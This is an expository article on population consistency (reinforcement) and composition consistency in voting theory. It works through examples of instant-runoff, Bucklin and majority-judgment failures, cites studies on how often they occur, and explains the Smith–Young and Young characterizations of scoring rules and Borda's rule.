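# Population consistency and composition consistency of voting rules

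## Ranked ballots, voting rules and ties

Population consistency and composition consistency are two conditions for voting rules from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Population consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters reach the same result, they also reach it when they vote together. Composition consistency requires that adding a near-copy of one option does not change the contest among the others, and that the choice between the copies is the same as if only they were on the ballot.

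Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that no rule can meet both population consistency and composition consistency if it doesn't use chance, follows the voters when they all agree, and produces ties only in exceptional cases. They also proved that one rule whose outcomes are lotteries meets both conditions.

### Profiles and rules

The options in an election are its alternatives, or candidates when they are people standing for office. Each voter submits a ranking of all the alternatives from best to worst, with no two level. The shorthand "abc" stands for a ballot that puts a above b and b above c. A profile is the full list of the voters' rankings. The following one, with twelve voters and three alternatives, comes from Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*:

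| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | abc |
| 4 | bca |
| 3 | cab |

A voting rule is a function that assigns to every profile a non-empty set of winning alternatives. If there is more than one winner, they tie. Population consistency compares elections with different voters, and composition consistency compares elections with different alternatives, so a rule must be defined for any finite number of voters and alternatives. The Borda rule, for example, is a family of point systems, one for each number of alternatives.

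This definition allows many rules. Three voters choosing between a and b can produce eight profiles, each with three possible outcomes (a, b or a tie), so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 different rules. Most are absurd, such as the rule that elects a whenever an odd number of voters prefer it, which Grossi (2021) gives as an exercise in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*. Theorists narrow the choice with axioms, which are properties that a sensible rule should have, and then ask which rules satisfy them. Population consistency and composition consistency are two such axioms.

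### Majority margins and the Condorcet winner

With two alternatives, the natural choice is to elect the one that more voters prefer. With three or more, we can still compare them two at a time. The majority margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. In the profile above, eight voters (the abc and cab groups) prefer a to b and four prefer b to a, so the margin of a over b is 4. Nine voters prefer b to c and three prefer c to b, so the margin of b over c is 6. Seven voters prefer c to a and five prefer a to c, so the margin of c over a is 2.

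A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one in these pairwise comparisons. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that such an alternative should win. The twelve voters have no Condorcet winner, because a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. The majority preference can therefore be cyclic even though no individual voter's ranking is, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. The usual illustration is the smallest example, which has three voters with ballots abc, bca and cab. Grossi cites McGarvey's theorem of 1953, which states that any list of pairwise wins and losses, cyclic or not, arises from some profile.

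Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that cycles can happen in practice but are probably not widespread. In simulations with 15 voters and a model of preferences common in political science, a Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three alternatives and in 59% with fifty. Political elections with a handful of candidates therefore normally have a Condorcet winner. The theory must still cover cycles, because a rule has to return something when one occurs and several of the proofs about merging and copying depend on profiles with cycles.

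### Seven common rules

Three of the rules are scoring rules, which give points for each position on a ballot and elect the alternatives with the highest total. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for any other. Anti-plurality, also called veto, gives one point for every place except the last, so it elects the alternatives that the fewest voters rank last. The Borda rule gives m − 1 points for first place among m alternatives, m − 2 for second, and so on down to 0. Grossi notes that Formula One also uses a scoring rule, with each race as a voter, and that from 1961 to 1990 the first six places in a race earned 9, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points.

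Among the twelve voters, a wins under plurality with five first places. Alternative b wins under anti-plurality, with three last places against four for a and five for c. Under Borda, a and b tie on 13 points and c has 10. They tie because an alternative's Borda score increases with the sum of its margins over the others, and that sum is 2 for both a (4 − 2) and b (6 − 4).

In each round, instant-runoff voting (IRV) eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to their next surviving choice. The last alternative left wins. Here c is eliminated first with three votes, which pass to a, and a then beats b by eight to four. IRV is also called the Hare rule, ranked-choice voting and, in some papers, single transferable vote (STV).

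The remaining three rules use the majority margins and elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. They differ in how they handle cycles.

Ranked Pairs goes through the pairwise victories from the largest margin to the smallest and locks each one in, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already locked. The result is a ranking, and its top alternative wins. With the twelve voters, the rule locks b over c (margin 6), then a over b (margin 4), and skips c over a (margin 2), so a wins.

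Schulze's rule uses chains of pairwise comparisons. The strength of a chain from x to y is the smallest margin along it, and x wins if, for every other y, the strongest chain from x to y is at least as strong as the strongest chain from y to x. Alternative a reaches b directly with strength 4, while b reaches a only through c, with strength 2. The chain from a to c through b has strength 4, while c's direct win over a has strength 2, so a wins again.

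Kemeny's rule elects the top alternative in the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the ballots. A ranking's disagreements are counted over all voters and all pairs of alternatives, with one for each pair that a voter orders the other way. For the twelve voters, abc has the lowest count, 14, followed by bca with 16, so a wins. The rule also has a statistical justification that goes back to Condorcet. Suppose a correct ranking exists, and every voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability above one half, independently of other pairs and other voters. The Kemeny ranking is then the one most likely to have produced the ballots.

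Two further profiles show how much the seven rules can disagree. The first, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, has 21 voters: 3 with abcd, 5 with acbd, 7 with bdca and 6 with cbda. The second, which Grossi uses to illustrate Kemeny's rule, has 60 voters: 23 with abc, 17 with bca, 2 with bac, 10 with cab and 8 with cba.

| Rule | 12 voters (cycle) | 21 voters (c is the Condorcet winner) | 60 voters (cycle) |
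|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a | a | a |
| Anti-plurality | b | b and c tie | b |
| Borda | a and b tie | b | b |
| IRV | a | b | a |
| Ranked Pairs | a | c | b |
| Schulze | a | c | b |
| Kemeny | a | c | b |

In the 21-voter election, plurality elects a, whom 13 voters rank last. Few people would defend that result, but choosing between b and c is harder. Alternative c beats b head to head, by 11 votes to 10, which is Condorcet's argument for electing c. Alternative b does much better over all comparisons taken together: every voter ranks it above d, and its Borda score is 44 against 38 for c. Jean-Charles de Borda and Condorcet argued over this question, and it is still disputed. The dispute matters for what follows because scoring rules, including Borda's, behave consistently when electorates merge, while rules that always elect the Condorcet winner can fail to.

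### Equal treatment and unavoidable ties

All seven rules satisfy two axioms of equal treatment, anonymity and neutrality. A rule is anonymous if the outcome stays the same whenever two voters swap ballots, so a table of counts is enough to describe a profile. A rule is neutral if swapping two alternatives a and b on every ballot also swaps them in the outcome. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) lists both among the standard axioms in work on scoring rules.

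Anonymity and neutrality together make some ties unavoidable. Suppose one voter has ballot ab, another has ballot ba, and the rule elects a alone. If we exchange the names a and b on both ballots, the winner must now be b, by neutrality. But the new profile contains the same two ballots, held by different voters, so by anonymity the winner must still be a. The rule must therefore give a tie. The same argument applies to the three-voter cycle abc, bca, cab. Replacing a by b, b by c and c by a throughout gives the same three ballots in a different order, so no single alternative can win. The twelve-voter profile is also a cycle, but its groups have different sizes, so no renaming reproduces it and an anonymous and neutral rule can elect a alone.

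A rule is resolute if it always selects a single winner. The argument just given shows that no anonymous and neutral rule can be resolute in general. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2022) defines the three properties separately at each profile, so one can ask at which profiles a rule satisfies all three and at which it cannot. In practice people break ties. Breaking them alphabetically violates neutrality because it favours a over b, and following one designated voter's ballot violates anonymity. Tossing a coin treats everyone alike but makes the outcome random.

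A weaker requirement is that a rule be decisive, meaning that it produces ties only in exceptional profiles. Borda is decisive. It ties a and b in the twelve-voter profile because their scores are exactly equal, and one more abc ballot breaks the tie by giving a 15 points to b's 14. The rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise declares all alternatives tied is not decisive, because small changes to the profile do not remove such ties. It produces a three-way tie in the twelve-voter profile, and the tie remains after the extra abc ballot because c still beats a, now by seven votes to six, and the cycle is intact.

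Ties can also occur in the middle of a procedure, when two alternatives share the fewest first places under IRV or two margins are equal under Ranked Pairs. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, considers every way of resolving such a tie and counts an alternative as a winner if it wins under at least one. Berker and colleagues do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead defines IRV as removing all the alternatives with the fewest first places at once.

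How a rule handles ties can reverse a result. Suppose four voters have abc, three have bca and three have cba. Alternatives b and c tie for the fewest first places, with three each. If b is eliminated, its votes pass to c, who beats a by six to four. If c is eliminated, b beats a by the same score. Following both branches gives a tie between b and c. Eliminating both at once leaves a as the sole winner, although six of the ten voters rank it last. Whether a rule passes a given test can therefore depend on which version of the rule is meant, as it does for Ranked Pairs.

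### Merging voters and adding alternatives

Suppose that two districts of a city use the same voting rule and elect the same candidate. Population consistency requires that this candidate also win when the city counts all the ballots together, as most people would expect. Plurality meets this requirement, because a candidate with the most first places in each district also has the most in total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a failure of the requirement the multiple districts paradox and includes IRV among the methods that suffer from it.

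The other question arises when somebody adds an alternative so similar to one already on the ballot that every voter ranks the two next to each other. Such alternatives are called clones. They are easy to create when the alternatives are not people. Berker and colleagues give the example of an organisation voting on drafts of its guiding principles, where anyone can submit a lightly edited version of an existing draft. Elections between people can have clones too. Nicolaus Tideman, who introduced the idea of clones into voting theory in 1987, recalled winning a grade school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

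That trick works because plurality splits the vote. If a twin of a joined the twelve-voter election and took two of a's five first places, b would win with four. Under anti-plurality a twin helps instead, because the two share last places. Before c has a twin, it has the most last places. If a twin of c joins and, of the five abc voters, three rank the twin last and two rank c last, c wins with two last places, against four for a and three each for b and the twin. Independence of clones, a weaker requirement than composition consistency, rules out both effects by requiring that adding a clone change neither whether its group wins nor whether any outsider does. Composition consistency also requires that the right member of the winning group be elected.

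Brandl and colleagues point out that each of the two main axioms protects against a different kind of manipulation by the people who organise an election. If a rule lacks population consistency, whoever divides the voters into districts or committees may gain by it, because an alternative that would lose the joint count can be made to win in every part. Whoever draws up the list of alternatives can exploit a lack of composition consistency by adding another version of a favourite or of a rival. Neither kind of manipulation requires the organiser to vote or to persuade anyone to misstate a preference, so a rule that gave voters no reason to lie could still be open to both. In a small committee, one person may well be able to do both, since the chair often decides whether subgroups vote separately and which motions go on the ballot.

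## Population consistency: merging electorates that agree

### Two versions of the condition

Let R′ and R″ be the profiles of two groups of voters who have no member in common and rank the same alternatives. R′ + R″ stands for the profile of both groups together, and f(R) for the set of alternatives that the rule f elects at profile R. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, define population consistency for finite electorates as the requirement that, for every such pair of profiles,

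f(R′) ∩ f(R″) ⊆ f(R′ + R″).

Every alternative that both districts elect must be among the winners of the merged election. Merging one district after another extends this requirement to any number of districts. The requirement does not apply when the districts have no winner in common. For example, a might beat c by five first places to four in one district, and b might beat c by five to four in another. Plurality then elects c in the joint count with eight first places, which does not violate the requirement.

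Reinforcement is the stronger version:

f(R′) ∩ f(R″) = f(R′ + R″) whenever f(R′) ∩ f(R″) is not empty.

Reinforcement requires the merged electorate to elect the shared winners and nobody else. Suppose that one district elects a and the other has a tie between a and b. Population consistency requires a to win the merged election, possibly together with b. Under reinforcement a must win alone, so the first district's result breaks the second district's tie. The two conditions differ only when the merged election ends in a tie. If it has a single winner and the districts share at least one winner, population consistency already implies that the merged winner is the only shared one.

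The Pareto rule is population consistent but fails reinforcement. It elects every alternative that is not Pareto-dominated, where x Pareto-dominates y if every voter prefers x to y. If nothing dominates a in one district, then for each rival at least one voter there prefers a. That voter is still present after the merger, so a remains undominated. Reinforcement fails when one district has a single ab voter, and so elects only a, while another has one ab voter and one ba voter, and so elects both alternatives. Only a wins in both districts, but the three voters together still elect a and b.

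A rule can thus satisfy population consistency by producing many ties. The rule that always ties all alternatives even satisfies reinforcement. Either condition is hard to satisfy only when the rule must also be decisive.

Brandl and Brandt credit the idea to three independent sources: Smith (1973), Young (1974) and Fine and Fine (1974). Young called it simply "consistency". Many authors call the multiple districts paradox the reinforcement paradox.

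### Copying the electorate and adding one voter

Two other conditions compare electorates of different sizes. A rule f is homogeneous if f(kR) = f(R) for every profile R and every whole number k, where kR contains k copies of each ballot in R. The result then depends only on the proportion of voters who cast each ballot.

For an anonymous rule, reinforcement implies homogeneity. A profile and its copy have the same winners, so the merged profile must have exactly those winners too, and the same argument applies to each further copy. Brandl and Brandt note that population consistency implies only f(R) ⊆ f(kR), so the original winners remain but others may join them. For example, a rule that elects a lone voter's favourite and declares all alternatives tied when there are two or more voters is population consistent, but doubling a one-voter electorate changes the result. Homogeneity does not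 imply population consistency either. IRV is homogeneous, because multiplying every count by k changes no comparison between them, but it is not population consistent.

A rule satisfies participation if no voter ever gets a worse result by voting than by staying at home. A violation is called the no-show paradox. Reinforcement guarantees a small part of participation if the rule always elects a lone voter's favourite. When a is among the winners and a voter who ranks a first joins, reinforcement makes a the sole winner, because the new voter counts as a one-person district that elects a.

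However, reinforcement does not guarantee full participation. A scoring rule that gives 3 points for first place, 0 for second and 2 for last satisfies reinforcement, because points from two districts add up, and it gives a lone voter their favourite. With ballots bac, bac and cab, b gets 8 points, c gets 7 and a gets 0, so b wins. If an abc voter joins, c rises to 9 and wins, although this voter prefers b to c. Ordinary scoring rules avoid this problem because they never give more points for a lower position.

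Participation does not imply reinforcement either. The maximin rule elects the alternative whose worst majority margin is highest. It satisfies participation when there are three alternatives and ties are broken by a fixed order. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) attribute this result to Hervé Moulin in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*. They also prove that maximin violates reinforcement once there are eight voters, as does every other rule that always elects the Condorcet winner.

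### How instant-runoff voting fails

Two districts with 13 voters each are enough to show the failure of IRV.

| | abc | bac | cab | IRV eliminates | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | b | a beats c, 7 to 6 |
| District 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | c | a beats b, 7 to 6 |
| Both together | 8 | 9 | 9 | a | b beats c, 17 to 9 |

In each district, a has the second-most first places and wins when the ballots of the weakest candidate (b in the first district, c in the second) transfer to it. In the merged electorate, b and c have nine first places each and a has only eight, so IRV eliminates a, even though a won both districts. No round has a tie for last place, so the failure does not depend on how the rule breaks such ties.

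The rule also violates participation in the merged election. If two of the nine cab voters stay at home, c has only seven first places and drops out first. Alternative a then beats b by 15 to 9. Those two voters prefer a to b, which wins if they vote.

McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, worked out exactly when a three-candidate election allows such a split. A failure requires the two parts to eliminate different candidates first. Otherwise, the candidate eliminated first in both parts also has the fewest first places in total, and whoever wins both final rounds wins the combined one. A failure is also impossible if some candidate has more than half of all first places, because that candidate has a majority in at least one part and wins there.

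The candidate who wins both parts but loses overall must have more than a quarter of the first places. To win a part in the second round, a candidate needs more first places than the eliminated candidate, and the other finalist must have less than half. The winner and the eliminated candidate therefore have more than half between them, and the winner has more than half of that. The third candidate can be very weak. The ballots from a 2023 Minneapolis city council election can be split so that the runner-up wins both parts, although the last-placed candidate had only 3.6% of first places.

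The failure can also occur when one part is tiny. McCune and Wilson give a family of examples, one of which starts with 2,990 ballots: 998 abc, 998 bac, 496 cab and 498 cba. Alternative c drops out and b beats a by 1,496 to 1,494. Nine late ballots then arrive: 2 abc, 3 bac and 4 cab. On their own, these also elect b, by 5 to 4 over c. But when all the ballots are counted together, c drops out first and a beats b by 1,500 to 1,499, even though each group elects b separately.

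### Two-round runoff, Bucklin and majority judgment

Two-round runoff elects any candidate with a majority of first places, and otherwise holds a final between the two candidates with the most first places. With three candidates it always elects the same winner as IRV, so the two districts above show that it also fails population consistency. Courtin, Mbih and colleagues (2010) proved in *The reinforcement axiom under sequential positional rules* that failures are possible for a family of elimination rules that includes IRV and the Coombs rule, which eliminates the candidate with the most last places.

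Bucklin's rule first counts first places and elects a candidate who has a majority. If there is none, it adds second places, then third places, until somebody reaches a majority, and it elects the candidate with the highest count at that stage. In the two districts above it elects a throughout, because every voter puts a first or second. It fails on a different pair:

- **District 1** has 4 abc and 3 bca. Alternative a wins at once with four of seven first places.
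- **District 2** has 1 abc, 2 bac and 2 cab. Nobody has three first places, but all five voters rank a first or second, so a wins at the second stage.

Of the twelve voters in the merged electorate, five rank a first, five rank b first and two rank c first, so no candidate has the seven votes needed. At the second stage b has ten votes and a has nine, so b wins. All seven voters in District 1 rank b first or second, but the count there stops after first places. The merged count includes their second places as well.

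Under majority judgment, voters grade the alternatives instead of ranking them, and the alternative with the highest median grade wins. An alternative can win in each of two districts and still lose when they are merged. Suppose that in one district three voters grade a excellent and two grade it poor, while all five grade b good. The medians are excellent for a and good for b, so a wins. In a second district all five voters grade a fair, while three grade b poor and two grade it good. The medians are fair for a and poor for b, so a wins again. In the merged electorate, a has three grades of excellent, five of fair and two of poor, so its median is fair. Alternative b has seven grades of good and three of poor, so its median is good and b wins. A merged median can fall anywhere between the medians of the two districts, and here it falls at the lower end for a and at the upper end for b.

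### How often failures happen

Estimates of how often IRV fails range from about one case in 5,000 to every case, depending on what researchers asked and how they modelled voters.

Plassmann and Tideman (2013), in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, simulated ballots for two elections and checked whether a candidate who won both lost when the ballots were combined. In their model, voters and candidates have positions on a plane, and each voter ranks the three candidates by distance. They chose the model's parameters to match rankings from actual elections and surveys, and simulated a million elections at each of 16 sizes. IRV failed in 0.37% of cases with 10 voters and in 0.02% with 1,000 or more. Bucklin failed most often of the 14 rules, in 1.00% of cases with 10 voters and about 0.33% in large electorates. Plurality, anti-plurality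 and Borda never failed.

McCune and Wilson began instead with a single election and asked whether any division of its ballots into two parts would produce a failure. If every possible combination of counts for the six rankings is equally likely, such a division exists in 191/768 of large elections, or 24.9%. Among elections in which no candidate has a majority of first places, the share is 56.8%. If each voter picks one of the six rankings at random, all six counts are nearly equal, and all 100,000 simulated elections allowed a failure.

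They also examined 416 real elections from the United States, Scotland and the American Psychological Association. When an election had more than three candidates, they ran IRV until three remained. In 103 of these elections, the ballots could be split into two parts in a way that violated population consistency. For 304 of the American elections, they knew the precinct of each ballot, so they could require both parts to consist of whole precincts.

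| Test for a failure of IRV | Elections | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Merge two separately generated electorates | Simulated, 1,000 or more voters | 0.02% |
| Search all splits of the ballots | Simulated, all combinations of counts equally likely | 24.9% |
| Search all splits of the ballots | Simulated, voters and candidates on a line | 16.6% |
| Search all splits of the ballots | 416 real elections | 24.8% |
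| Search all groupings of whole precincts | 304 real elections | 3.0% |
| Search all groupings of state House or similar districts | 84 real elections | 1.2% |

McCune and Wilson expect that they would also find very low rates if they split each real election once at random. The low figure is therefore the better estimate of how often merging two existing districts would produce a failure. The high figures measure how often someone who had seen all the ballots could construct one. Even the 3.0% comes from a search over every grouping of precincts, so a division fixed in advance, such as north and south, would fail less often.

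Some of these groupings look natural. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Nick Resnick won the two northernmost precincts of the district and also won the other fourteen taken together, but lost the election. In Alaska's special House election of the same year, hundreds of groupings of state House districts make Nick Begich the winner of both parts, though in none of those found do both parts form connected regions. Begich was the Condorcet winner but had the fewest first-place votes overall, so IRV eliminated him first.

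### The case for the condition and the main objection

The basic argument for population consistency is that how officials divide voters for counting has nothing to do with which candidate deserves to win. If the north and the south of a city each choose a, combining their ballots gives neither half a reason to want someone else. The condition also protects against organisers who would divide the voters to suit a favourite. McCune and Wilson consider a failure more serious when the parts are real groups, divided by geography, race or education, than when they are arbitrary piles of ballots. A candidate who wins among both graduates and non-graduates but loses overall has a complaint that voters can understand.

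McCune and Wilson also give a practical argument. Under a scoring rule, each precinct can report one total per candidate, and a central office only has to add them up. Under IRV, the office needs the number of ballots with each ranking. This is an advantage of scoring rules, but it doesn't come from population consistency. Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule violate population consistency, yet they need only the number of voters who prefer each candidate to each other one, which the office can add up just as easily.

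The main objection is that two districts can agree on a as the winner and disagree about everything else, and the merged ballots contain that disagreement. McCune and Wilson compare the failure to Simpson's paradox, where a pattern that holds in each of two groups disappears or reverses in the pooled data. On this view, the condition should apply only when the districts agree on more than the winner. Some rules that fail the original condition satisfy a weaker one of this kind. IRV keeps the shared winner if both districts eliminate candidates in the same order. Kemeny's rule keeps it if both districts have the same best ranking, because a ranking's total disagreement with the merged ballots is the sum of its disagreements with the ballots in each district.

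How much this objection excuses a failure depends on what the districts disagree about. In the IRV example, a majority in each district prefers a to b, a to c and b to c, and each of these majorities is 17 to 9 in the merged electorate. The districts differ only in which candidate has the fewest first places, and it is hard to see why a should lose because of that. The objection has more force for rules based on majority margins. These rules can fail when the two districts have majority cycles that run in opposite directions, so that merging the ballots cancels the cycles and leaves a Condorcet winner whom neither district elected.

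## Why scoring rules pass and few others do

### Points add up

Scoring rules satisfy reinforcement because points add up across electorates. Let s(x, R) be the total number of points that alternative x receives at profile R. For any two districts,

s(x, R′ + R″) = s(x, R′) + s(x, R″).

If x has the highest total score in both districts, no other alternative can have a higher combined score, so x wins the merged election. If y scores lower than x in at least one district, its combined score is also lower, so only alternatives that win both districts win the merged election.

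The proof works for any number of points per position. It also covers composite scoring rules, which break ties with another scoring rule, for example by electing the plurality winners with the highest Borda score. If two districts share plurality winners, those candidates are the plurality winners of the merged electorate, and each one's Borda score there is the sum of its scores in the two districts.

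### The theorem of Smith and Young

A voting rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement must be a scoring rule or a composite scoring rule. Smith proved this for rules that rank all the alternatives in *Aggregation of Preferences with a Variable Electorate* (1973), and H. Peyton Young proved it for rules that elect a set of winners in *Social Choice Scoring Functions* (1975).

The theorem allows some odd scoring rules, such as the one that gives zero points to every position and so ties all alternatives. Others give more points to lower positions, and Smith needed a separate monotonicity condition to exclude them. As Brandt and colleagues note, Young's theorem assumes an infinite supply of potential voters, because the proof relies on copying and merging electorates without limit.

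IRV, Ranked Pairs, Schulze's rule and Kemeny's rule are all anonymous and neutral, but none is a scoring rule, so each must violate reinforcement at some profile. Kemeny's rule does satisfy a version of reinforcement when the outcome is a whole ranking. The theorem does not cover rules that satisfy only population consistency, such as the Pareto rule.

A further condition, continuity, leaves only the plain scoring rules. A rule f is continuous if, for any two profiles R and R′,

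f(nR + R′) ⊆ f(R) for every sufficiently large n.

If enough copies of R join the electorate, the voters in R′ can break a tie among the winners at R but cannot make any other alternative win. Plurality with Borda as a tie-breaker violates this condition. With one acb ballot and one bac ballot, a and b tie under plurality, and a wins on Borda score by 3 to 2. If a single bac voter joins a million copies of this electorate, b has one more first place than a and wins, even though each copy alone elects a. Under Borda alone, a remains the only winner if there are at least two copies.

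Continuity excludes very little, since a composite rule differs from its main scoring rule only when the main totals are exactly equal. Reinforcement accounts for almost all of what the theorem excludes.

### Convex regions and the lines between them

*The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules* (Merlin, 2003) gives a short version of the proof for rules that rank the alternatives. For these rules, reinforcement applies to each pair of alternatives. If one district ranks a above b and the other ranks a above b or ties them, the merged electorate must rank a above b. If both districts tie them, the merged electorate must also tie them.

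An anonymous rule depends only on how many voters cast each ballot, so a profile with three alternatives is a list of six counts, or a point in six-dimensional space. Because reinforcement implies homogeneity, the counts can also be fractions. They can be negative too, because a profile with one copy of every ranking is a complete tie, and adding or subtracting it doesn't change the outcome.

Now fix two alternatives, a and b. For each position on the ballot, take the number of voters who put a there and subtract the number who put b there. If all these differences are zero, a and b must tie. With three alternatives, every such profile is a combination of four small groups of ballots:

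- cab and cba
- acb and bca
- abc, bca and cab
- acb, bac and cba

In each group, some renaming of the alternatives turns a into b and leaves the ballots as they were, so a and b must tie by anonymity and neutrality. By reinforcement, they also tie in every combination of the groups. If two profiles have the same position differences, they differ only by such a combination, so the rule must rank a and b the same way in both.

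The comparison between a and b therefore depends only on three differences, d₁, d₂ and d₃, for first, second and third place. They sum to zero, so they describe a point in a plane. The points where a ranks above b form a convex region, which contains every point between any two of its points. This is because a point in between represents a merger of copies of the two electorates. The points where b ranks above a form the mirror image of this region, which is also convex. Unless the rule ties everything, the two regions fill the plane except for their boundary, so a straight line through the origin separates them. With more alternatives, the line becomes a hyperplane.

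The direction perpendicular to this line consists of three numbers, one for each position, and these are the scores. Alternative a ranks above b if the differences, each multiplied by its position's score, add up to more than zero. By neutrality, the same scores apply to every other pair. The line is d₁ = 0 for plurality, 2d₁ + d₂ = 0 for Borda, and d₁ + d₂ = 0 for anti-plurality. The twelve-voter profile from the first section (5 abc, 4 bca, 3 cab) has differences 1, −2 and 1, so a ranks above b under plurality (total 1), ties with b under Borda (0), and ranks below b under anti-plurality (−1).

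The separating line may contain profiles where a and b do not tie. The same argument then divides the line into a part for a and a part for b, which yields a second list of scores for breaking ties. With m alternatives, repeating this can produce up to m − 1 lists. Continuity rules out every list after the first, because otherwise a tiny group of voters could push a profile off the line and reverse the result.

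IRV fails because its regions are not convex. The two 13-voter districts from the previous section both lie in the region where a wins, but the merged electorate, halfway between them, lies in b's region. The regions do have flat boundaries, since each elimination compares sums of ballot counts. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) studies all rules whose winner depends only on which side of each of finitely many hyperplanes a profile lies. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer had characterised the same class by anonymity and a local form of reinforcement, which applies only within each of finitely many groups of profiles. For IRV, each group can consist of the profiles with the same elimination order.

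### What singles out Borda

The theorem does not determine the scores, but one or two more axioms can. In 1974 Young proved that Borda's rule is the only neutral rule that satisfies reinforcement, faithfulness and cancellation. Faithfulness requires that a lone voter's favourite win. Cancellation requires that all alternatives tie whenever every majority margin is zero.

With one abc ballot and one cba ballot, each pair of alternatives is tied one to one, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. If a scoring rule gives 1 point for first place, s for second and 0 for third, a and c receive 1 point each and b receives 2s. Plurality (s = 0) elects a and c, and anti-plurality (s = 1) elects b. All three tie only if s = ½, which is Borda's rule with the points halved.

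For longer ballots, the first step is to show that only the margins matter. Suppose that R and T have the same margins, and let S contain the reverse of every ballot in T. All margins are zero in R + S and in S + T, so the rule ties all alternatives in both. By reinforcement, R + S + T then has the same winners as T and the same winners as R, so R and T have the same winners. Swapping ballots between voters leaves the margins unchanged, so Young did not have to assume anonymity.

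Swapping two neighbours on a ballot changes the margin between them by 2, wherever they are ranked. A scoring rule that depends only on margins must therefore add the same number of points for each step up the ballot, as Borda's does. Continuity is unnecessary because a second list of scores with equal steps would break no ties. Faithfulness excludes only the rule that always declares a complete tie and the rule that elects the candidate with the lowest Borda score.

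The case for Borda thus depends on cancellation. Someone who thinks b is a good compromise between an abc voter and a cba voter will reject cancellation, as will someone who thinks first places matter in themselves. Other axioms lead to other scoring rules. Merlin reports a theorem by Dominique Lepelley that plurality is the only continuous rule satisfying anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement that always elects any alternative that more than half of the voters rank first. Suppose a first place earns 1 point, a second place s and a third place 0. With 51 abc ballots and 49 bca ballots, a receives 51 points and b receives 49 + 51s, so b wins if s is greater than 2/51. Every smaller positive s fails in the same way in a larger electorate with a narrower majority.

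Baldwin's rule uses Borda scores but violates reinforcement, although it satisfies cancellation. It repeatedly removes the alternatives with the lowest Borda score and recalculates the scores among those left. Goto and Nakada (2026) show in *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers* that it satisfies a version of reinforcement for last place: if two electorates share some of their worst alternatives, the merged electorate ranks exactly those last. This holds because the first round is an ordinary Borda count, and Borda scores add across electorates. In later rounds the two electorates may have different alternatives left, so their scores need not add up.

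### Approval, range voting and other ballots

Smith and Young assumed that every ballot is a ranking. Approval voting does not fit this assumption. Voters approve as many alternatives as they like, and the alternative with the most approvals wins. Two voters may both rank a over b over c but approve different sets. A voter who values a, b and c at 1, 0.9 and 0 has reason to approve a and b, while one who values them at 1, 0.1 and 0 may approve only a.

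*Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption* (Myerson 1995) allows any finite set of possible ballots. A scoring rule here assigns a number of points to each alternative for each kind of ballot, and the highest total wins. Neutrality requires that every renaming of the alternatives have a matching renaming of the ballots. Myerson proved that any rule that depends only on the ballot counts and satisfies neutrality, reinforcement and continuity is a scoring rule in this sense.

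Approval voting and range voting are such rules. In range voting, voters grade each alternative on a scale, such as 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. Majority judgment can use the same ballots, but it compares medians instead of totals and fails population consistency. Letting voters express more than a ranking therefore helps a rule pass only if the rule adds up points. The theorem does not determine how many points an approval is worth, so a rule could, for example, give less weight to approvals on ballots that approve many alternatives. *Voting with Partial Orders* gives further axioms under which only standard approval voting remains.

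Without neutrality, a rule can satisfy reinforcement and continuity and still not be a scoring rule. Myerson's example has four alternatives and ballots in three colours:

- Alternative 2 is at least level with 1 if there are at least twice as many blue ballots as red.
- Alternative 3 is at least level with 2 if there are at least twice as many red ballots as yellow.
- Alternative 1 is at least level with 3 if there are at least twice as many yellow ballots as blue.

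When the colours are equally common, alternative 1 is ahead of 2, 2 is ahead of 3, and 3 is ahead of 1. Point totals cannot form such a cycle, so no system of points fits the four regions, even though all of them are convex. The rule still produces a winner because alternative 4 wins whenever the colours are roughly balanced.

Myerson also gives a reason to want reinforcement that doesn't depend on districts. Apart from a technical condition, reinforcement is equivalent to requiring that the same change in some voters' ballots never favour b over a in one election and a over b in another. IRV violates this. In the merged electorate of the previous section, two cab voters change the winner from a to b. If the same two join 5 abc and 6 bac voters, they change the winner from b to a. Under a scoring rule, their ballots always add the same number of points to a's lead over b, so they know whether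 they are helping a or b.

### Voting over intervals

Researchers have since extended the geometric argument to other kinds of outcomes. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) uses separating hyperplanes to derive scores for whole committees. According to *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024), the corresponding theorem for rules that output a ranking is still a conjecture if reinforcement applies only when two electorates agree on the entire ranking.

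*Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (Lederer, 2025) considers alternatives with a fixed order from left to right, such as start times for a dinner. Each voter reports an interval of times, and the rule elects exactly one time. Because there are no ties, population consistency and reinforcement are the same condition. If the rule elects seven o'clock for each of two groups, it must also elect seven o'clock for the two groups combined.

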